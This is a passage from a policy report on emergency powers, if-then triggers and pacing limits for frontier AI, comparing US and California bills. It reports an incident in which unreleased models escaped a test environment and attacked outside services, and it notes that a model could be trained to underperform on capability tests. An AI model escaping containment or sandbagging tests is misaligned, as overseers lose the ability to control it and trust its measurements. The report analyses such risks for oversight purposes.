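| How fast | On delivery of the order | Release waits for approval | After a court hearing |
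| Internal models | Yes | Not through approval at release | Apparently, by court order |
| How long | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Until approval | Depends on the order |
| Who reviews | Hearing, then federal courts, with reports to Congress | Probably the courts | The judge, from the start |

The company must also be able to carry out the order. Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the biggest AI companies to be able to switch off their strongest models at all times. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

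The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary of Commerce's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. For Homeland Security to use its own power on those grounds, the separate law granting that power would have to refer expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

### Which powers would have worked in July?

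The off-switch bill was a response to the July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside services. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the bill's launch on 23 July, the same day Obernolte and Trahan announced their own bill.

Existing law gave governments few usable emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was a poor fit because it covers foreign threats, and this one came from an American company. The US government could have used the Defense Production Act to make OpenAI hand over information, but probably not to make it stop using the models. The EU's enforcement powers did not begin until August, and the models weren't on the market. Britain could have acted only if the attack had threatened serious damage there, and even then could not have controlled computers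 in another country.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have helped, since OpenAI had not asked to release the models. The FRONTIER Act would have applied to them because it covers internal use, and officials would have received a report. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident", including losing control of a model, require no harm. The government would therefore learn about a wide range of incidents but could act only on very large risks.

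The July incident might have met the test even though the attack itself probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, because the test concerns what a model might do next. A Secretary could have argued that models able to escape, seize computers and attack strangers without instruction might do much worse the following week. That argument seems reasonable, and a provisional order would have kept the models offline while OpenAI showed that it had fixed the weakness. If the company had already fixed it, there would have been little reason for an order.

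No emergency order would have stopped the attack while it was happening, because software can attack a service within minutes and an official who learns of it the next day can only prevent a repeat. During the first hours, the outcome depends on the developer's own containment, monitoring and off switch. Action under Anthropic's draft would have been slower still, unless its provisions on escaped models allow a faster response.

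Officials also have to hear about the incident. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for independent checks before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it. Officials could also find out quickly from government evaluators inside the company.

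### Does "imminent" come too late?

Faster AI research does not by itself harm anyone. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, while METR had judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low. An official who read both assessments would have had strong evidence that progress was speeding up but little evidence that a disaster was coming.

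The FRONTIER Act's usefulness at that point depends on its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the July text gives as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. Under that reading, a Secretary could act against a company whose automated research was likely to produce models it couldn't control, because a model evading control is one of the kinds of incident that count.

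A court might read the text more narrowly. Judges normally follow a law's own definitions, but a word's everyday meaning sometimes influences how they apply its definition, and "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the text sets no minimum probability. If experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, successive Secretaries might disagree about whether the risk was material.

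The narrow reading works well for a capability jump that produces an obviously dangerous model, but badly for sustained acceleration, because stopping one company for 45 days may achieve very little by the time harm is plainly imminent. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, rivals that the order didn't cover would improve about threefold during its 45 days if it began in month 15. If it began in month 18, they would improve more than 60-fold, unless something slowed the process down.

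Lowering the bar for every order would create a different problem, since an official could then shut down a company on the strength of a graph. A better approach might be to match the evidence to the burden. Signs of acceleration could justify a demand for data or an immediate inspection. A short freeze on expanding automated research would need stronger evidence, and only a specific danger would justify suspending a model for months. The FRONTIER Act already distinguishes provisional orders from final ones, but both require an imminent catastrophic risk. (The SAFE AI Act, a third bill, would also let officials limit the growth of capabilities directly.)

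### Frazier's case against constant emergencies

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier worries that fear of catastrophic AI risks will make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He raises this concern in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

This objection is difficult because regulators would want to act early if AI progress kept accelerating. If officials may act on forecasts, they can almost always find one that justifies acting. AI companies regularly predict enormous changes within a few years, so the emergency might never end.

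Much in the American record supports Frazier. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises a study by two law professors, who find that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive. In *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) notes that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has complained of a situation in which "everything is an emergency".

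The clearest example is from 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) points out that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low and that Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Trump said "I didn't need to do this" and explained that declaring an emergency would be faster.

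Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend a wider use of emergency powers, arguing that governments can use them for good ends. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, object that presidents would still be abusing the powers unlawfully, even if their purposes seem good. Chachko and Linos reply in Notice & Comment that their test is meant for stable democracies where courts review emergency measures and expiry dates limit them.

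Frazier's warning applies more strongly to general emergency powers than to a narrow one. If Congress passes no AI law and a frightening model appears, the president may still declare a national emergency and stretch an older law to cover the model. That declaration would last a year and require no technical finding. A specific power with strict limits could make this less likely, especially if it is the only one officials may use. But if the limits are weak, Congress will only have added another standby power.

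### Limits that work when nobody is paying attention

The first protection is a narrow definition of an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents would prevent a Secretary from citing job losses or offensive chatbots as emergencies, whereas the National Emergencies Act doesn't define an emergency at all. But a new kind of danger might not be on the list. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves much to judgement, so Congress couldn't rely on it alone.

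Expiry dates are probably more effective than congressional review because they work even if Congress does nothing. The law requires Congress to review national emergencies twice a year, but it ignored this duty until recently, according to Waldman, who heads the Brennan Center for Justice. Congress could originally end an emergency by majority vote without the president's signature, but that provision proved unconstitutional, so the president can now veto the attempt. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*, but that took support from both parties.

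Most reformers would therefore end an emergency automatically unless legislators voted to keep it.

| Power | When it ends without the legislature's approval |
|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, now | After a year, but the president can renew it |
| National Emergencies Act, as the Cato Institute would amend it | 20 days or a similarly short period |
| National Emergencies Act, under the proposed ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 days |
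| IEEPA, as the Cato Institute would amend it | 90 days |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Seven days after ministers present the regulations to Parliament |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |

The Cato Institute's 2022 proposals and the ARTICLE ONE Act would both leave the decision to legislators. The Act passed its committees in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress, according to Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a Secretary could renew a final order indefinitely without a vote, as long as each renewal had a new finding. Congress could fix this by requiring its own approval for a second renewal. If each order ran its full length, that renewal would come about seven months after the first order at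 the earliest.

Speed and fairness conflict most over court review. Under the July text, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. The hearing before that would be held within the Commerce Department, so the Secretary would be judging their own order. A company could lose 45 days of business to a mistake or a grudge. Anthropic's draft removes this danger but lets the model run while the department prepares its case.

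A compromise would let an order take effect at once and lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. Temporary restraining orders in American courts work similarly. A judge can issue one within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side, in which case it normally expires within 14 days. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) wants firmer limits across all emergency powers, and EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) lists closer court review among them.

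Reports to the legislature help the other protections work. Under the July text, four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, with its reasons and any technical assessment, and a summary of all orders twice a year. The assessment is the most useful part, because legislators could ask outside experts to judge the evidence. The public would see only final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions.

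These limits would not stop an official from using the threat of an order to get something else from a company, since a threat leaves no document to review. They also would not help if the Secretary ignored a real danger. The auditor would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the July text sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

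## Can rules trigger automatically or limit the pace?

A law can set in advance what happens when AI reaches a stated level, so officials don't have to make a new decision while progress is fast. It can also limit how quickly companies automate AI research. By early December 2026, legislators in Washington and California had proposed several such limits, but none had become law. Anthropic had adopted a short waiting period of its own.

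### If this happens, then do that

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued for "if-then commitments" in 2024. A company or government makes such a commitment before it knows what future models can do. If a model gains a specified ability, its developer must hold it back until specified protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, its developer would have to hold it back until customers couldn't easily get that help.

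People who disagree about how AI will develop can still agree on a rule that takes effect only if a specified event happens. Someone who thinks AI will never automate its own research gives up little by accepting limits that would start only if it did. IFP sees the same advantage in setting thresholds for automated research.

The leading companies' safety frameworks are if-then commitments, but each company writes its own conditions, checks whether it has met them and decides what follows. Anthropic's policy, for instance, did not require the company to slow down when it met its own threshold in November.

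Legislators can write the same structure into law. In contingent legislation, they pass a complete rule that takes effect only once someone establishes a stated fact. For example, in 1890 the US Congress let in sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free but told the president to end the exemption for countries that taxed American goods unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1892, reasoning that Congress had made the rule and the president only had to establish the fact.

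American unemployment insurance leaves even less to judgement. Extra weeks of benefits begin in a state without another vote when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. But the government has collected those figures for decades and has no comparable series for AI.

### Building a trigger

A rule could, for example, bar a developer from using a model for AI research for 60 days once the model can solve at least half of a set of research problems. Whoever drafts such a rule would have to make five choices.

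**The measure** should change before the danger arrives. Success on problems that the model has never seen is probably the best available choice.

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for a response and high enough that the rule isn't always in force. A law could use several thresholds, requiring monthly reports once a model solves a quarter of the problems and triggering the 60-day stop once it solves half.

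Whoever takes the measurements should have no stake in the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor chosen and paid by the company may fear losing the next contract, so it would be safer for the regulator to assign one.

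**The default action** is what happens if officials do nothing. It can become stricter with each breach. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, one failure pauses only the work concerned. Repeated failures suspend the whole team's permission to release work and require the company to withdraw the affected releases. A trigger also needs a default for a test that never happens. If a company refuses access, the law could treat the model as having reached the threshold, since otherwise refusing would be the easiest way to avoid the rule.

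The appeal should consider only whether the measurement was right, not whether the rule is wise. If appealing lifted the stop immediately, every company would appeal. Keeping the stop in force during a quick appeal is harsher on a company that turns out to be right, which is a reason to keep the first stop short.

### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Model A's true success rate on such problems is 40% and Model B's is 60%, so the rule should stop only B. But on a test of 20 problems, A will solve ten or more by chance about a quarter of the time, which is a false alarm. B will solve fewer than ten about one time in eight, which is a missed alarm. The table assumes that success on one problem doesn't affect success on another.

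| Test | Chance of a false alarm (Model A) | Chance of a missed alarm (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 problems | 24% | 13% |
| 100 problems | 3% | 2% |
| 20 problems, then 20 new ones, with half needed both times | 6% | 24% |
| 20 problems, then 100 new ones, with half needed both times | Under 1% | 14% |

A false alarm would delay A's developer by 60 days, during which rivals' models would improve by about 40% if capability doubles every four months. A missed alarm could be worse, because B's developer might use B to build a successor before the next test, and nobody could undo that research.

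The last row of the table suggests a reasonable compromise. Reaching half on the short test could start a two-week stop immediately, and the result of the long test could determine whether it continues to 60 days. A's developer would still face a needless two-week stop about a quarter of the time, but hardly ever a needless 60-day one.

A larger test doesn't help if the testing is biased. B might solve 60% of the problems with its developer's own software but only 45% with the testers'. A test of 20 problems would then miss it 59% of the time. A test of 100 would miss it even more often, 82% of the time, because it measures the wrong number more precisely. The testers would need the developer's tools as well as its model.

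### What does "pacing" mean?

A trigger lets AI progress at full speed until it reaches the threshold. Pacing is a shaping action, meant to keep progress slow enough for institutions to follow. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

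The signatories believed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to pace that work was a good answer. The Institute for Progress pointed out that the letter does not specifically justify any of these claims and is general enough to cover many policies. It found real evidence for the first claim but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments.

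IFP therefore proposes an if-then approach to pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, or make AI and society safer. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, but not so fast that something like Claude Mythos arrived every day.

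Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing more simply, as controlling when AI systems above a given capability are developed in a country. Lifland and the others, who work at the AI Futures Project, spent most of a week on their ideas and call them tentative. They think the US government could require pacing almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. They offer four options:

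1. **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Companies could be required to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. **Compute limits.** A company would spend at least, say, 70% of its computing power on running models for outside users and 25% on safety research.
3. **A delay** before a company may use a new model for AI research, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.
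4. **A risk limit**, with independent assessors judging whether each company stays below it.

They would start with the simplest measure and move to harder ones later, choosing either the compute limits or the delay.

The compute limits are severe, leaving at most 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including training more capable models. But because the limits are percentages, that 5% amounts to more computing power as the company grows. If the company's total grew 3.3-fold in a year, about as fast as the world's AI capacity, the 5% would equal 16.5% of what it had at the start. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, so this option still needs officials who can act quickly.

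They consider the risk limit the best option if officials could run it well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. It is also the easiest to abuse or bungle, since assessing risk is subjective. Their example limit, less than 1% existential risk a month, is very loose. A company that used its full allowance would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Five such companies with independent risks would together run a risk of about 45%.

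### Amodei's fourteen days

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

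Anthropic also took two steps on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that it is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the decisive level of capability. Even if every wait held up the whole process by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Six waits of 90 days would add about 18 months. The true delay would be shorter,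 since a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. (Amodei does describe the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.)

Another way to judge a wait is by how far behind the frontier it keeps the models that do the research. The table compares the time horizon of the newest model a company could use for research with that of the newest model it has, assuming new models arrive continuously.

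| Wait after training | If horizons double every four months | If they double every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own) | 92% | 73% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure for a law) | 71% | 25% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 60% | 13% |
| 9 months (Lifland and colleagues) | 21% | 0.2% |

A fixed wait therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, without any new decision by officials. It also weakens the feedback that makes acceleration dangerous. In the earlier example, capability reached infinity after 20 months because each improvement immediately sped up the next. Under a nine-month wait, any model doing AI research would have finished training at least nine months earlier. The company could run more copies of these models, but it couldn't yet use their better successors.

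### Comparing the bills

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, as the first bill in Congress to deal directly with pacing. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or within limits on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Jacobs says the bill is built to adapt as the technology changes (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

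Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost at once. If capability doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold before officials can set the first limit on growth.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls, according to Stan (2026), *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. If officials are slow, the ban stays in place, whereas under the SAFE AI Act development continues without limits.

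A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The ban covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The first criterion is hard to apply because AI already outperforms people at some mental tasks and fails at others.

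California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, comes closest to Lifland and colleagues' proposals. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December with the state attorney general's support. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

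Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work and building more capable models, and independent evaluators would check the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The emergency office could require developers to spend a minimum share of that computing power on reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing such limits. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill might also allow limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even absolute limits.

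| Bill | What it limits | If officials do nothing | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Growth in capabilities, or the inputs to development | No limits on growth | The Commerce Department's testing centre |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | The ban continues | A new federal agency |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The most advanced AI, and superintelligence permanently | The pause continues | A new federal department, except for superintelligence |
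| SB 27 (California) | Share of compute, and use of new models for AI research | The existing limits probably continue | The state's emergency office, every quarter |

SB 27 is best suited to fast progress, because capability would grow only about 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews at the current pace, and officials could adjust the limits without a new law. But if the Legislature passed it in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a more drastic package from other California lawmakers, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

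Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have supported it a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the risk of waiting is greater. Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bill, though one OpenAI researcher who likes other parts of it worries about limiting companies by their share of compute.

### Would foreign competitors overtake?

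If only American companies slow down, Chinese ones might catch up. Amodei gives this as a reason for rejecting a pause, and wants strict chip export controls to continue while the two governments talk. Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese models trail the frontier by about eight months. Six 90-day waits could add up to about 18 months of delay, more than twice that lead, though each would probably cause less than the full 90 days.

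Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing the pace of American AI development would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but the effect shrinks as Chinese companies catch up, because a developer that has caught up no longer depends on copying.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) concludes that domestic pacing is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

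An agreement would require each side to check what the other's computers are doing. IFP recommends that government and industry start building the technology for this now, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without its help.

International thresholds have some political support. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission.

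Under this trigger, governments would meet by default. That could save them weeks of arguing over whether to meet, but they would still have to agree on what to do. The leaders named no thresholds, and the original signatories did not include the US or China, where the strongest models are made.

### Could companies get round the limits?

Any limit gives companies a reason to relabel their work. A developer short of research compute might call an experiment safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Lifland and colleagues propose making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the compute set aside for safety research, which would avoid arguments over each case. A company would then gain little from labeling valuable work as safety research, because its rivals could read the results.

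That remedy doesn't cover the other 70%. A company could sell computing time to a friendly firm that does AI research and count it as serving a customer. Auditors would have to check who the largest customers are and what they do, so the access they are given matters as much as the percentages.

A waiting period has loopholes. Developers update their models continually, so a company might claim that its latest version is a small revision of one that finished training months ago. It could also use the new model to write training data for an older one that has already completed its waiting period. The law would need to restart the waiting period after any large gain in capability, and to treat a model trained on another model's outputs as new. Both rules need good tests, and Leicht warned that a company could train its model to do badly on them.

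White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favour of SB 27, thinks companies are neglecting basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind. The same competitive pressure would push them to exploit loopholes, but if a limit binds every leading company, each falls less far behind by obeying it.

### What would slower progress cost?

More capable AI could bring faster economic growth and new medicines, and even a six-month delay would matter a great deal to some patients. In his first essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

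The drawbacks of a ban on automated research depend on what companies do with the resources instead. IFP wants them to put more into current models and applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hospitals and laboratories are still learning to use existing AI, so the public might lose little for a while. The public would lose more from a long ban, especially if the agency that has to lift it has no deadline.

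Some experts see no reason to accept even a small burden. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". If the sceptics are right, a threshold that AI never reaches would require almost nothing of companies beyond testing, whereas a compute cap or a waiting period would restrict them from the first day.

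### What counts as automated research?

Engineers use the same model to fix a shopping website and to write the code that trains its successor, so a rule about automated research has to distinguish between these uses. Anthropic's waiting period distinguishes them by purpose and covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A safety experiment or a repair to shared software falls outside that wording even if it improves the next model.

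Khanna's bill appears to use how independently the model acts as its test. This test is easier to understand but may cover very little, because companies can keep a person in the process who approves everything. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. They quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Under a rule based on autonomy, one such person could be enough for the research to count as human-led.

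The compute limits avoid much of this difficulty by listing what companies must do with their computing power instead of what they mustn't. Everything outside the two required shares has to fit into the last 5%, so auditors don't have to decide whether an experiment is automated research. But developing a tool like AlphaFold would have to fit there too, along with training the next frontier model. To encourage such tools, as IFP wants, legislators would have to give them their own share and define what belongs in it.
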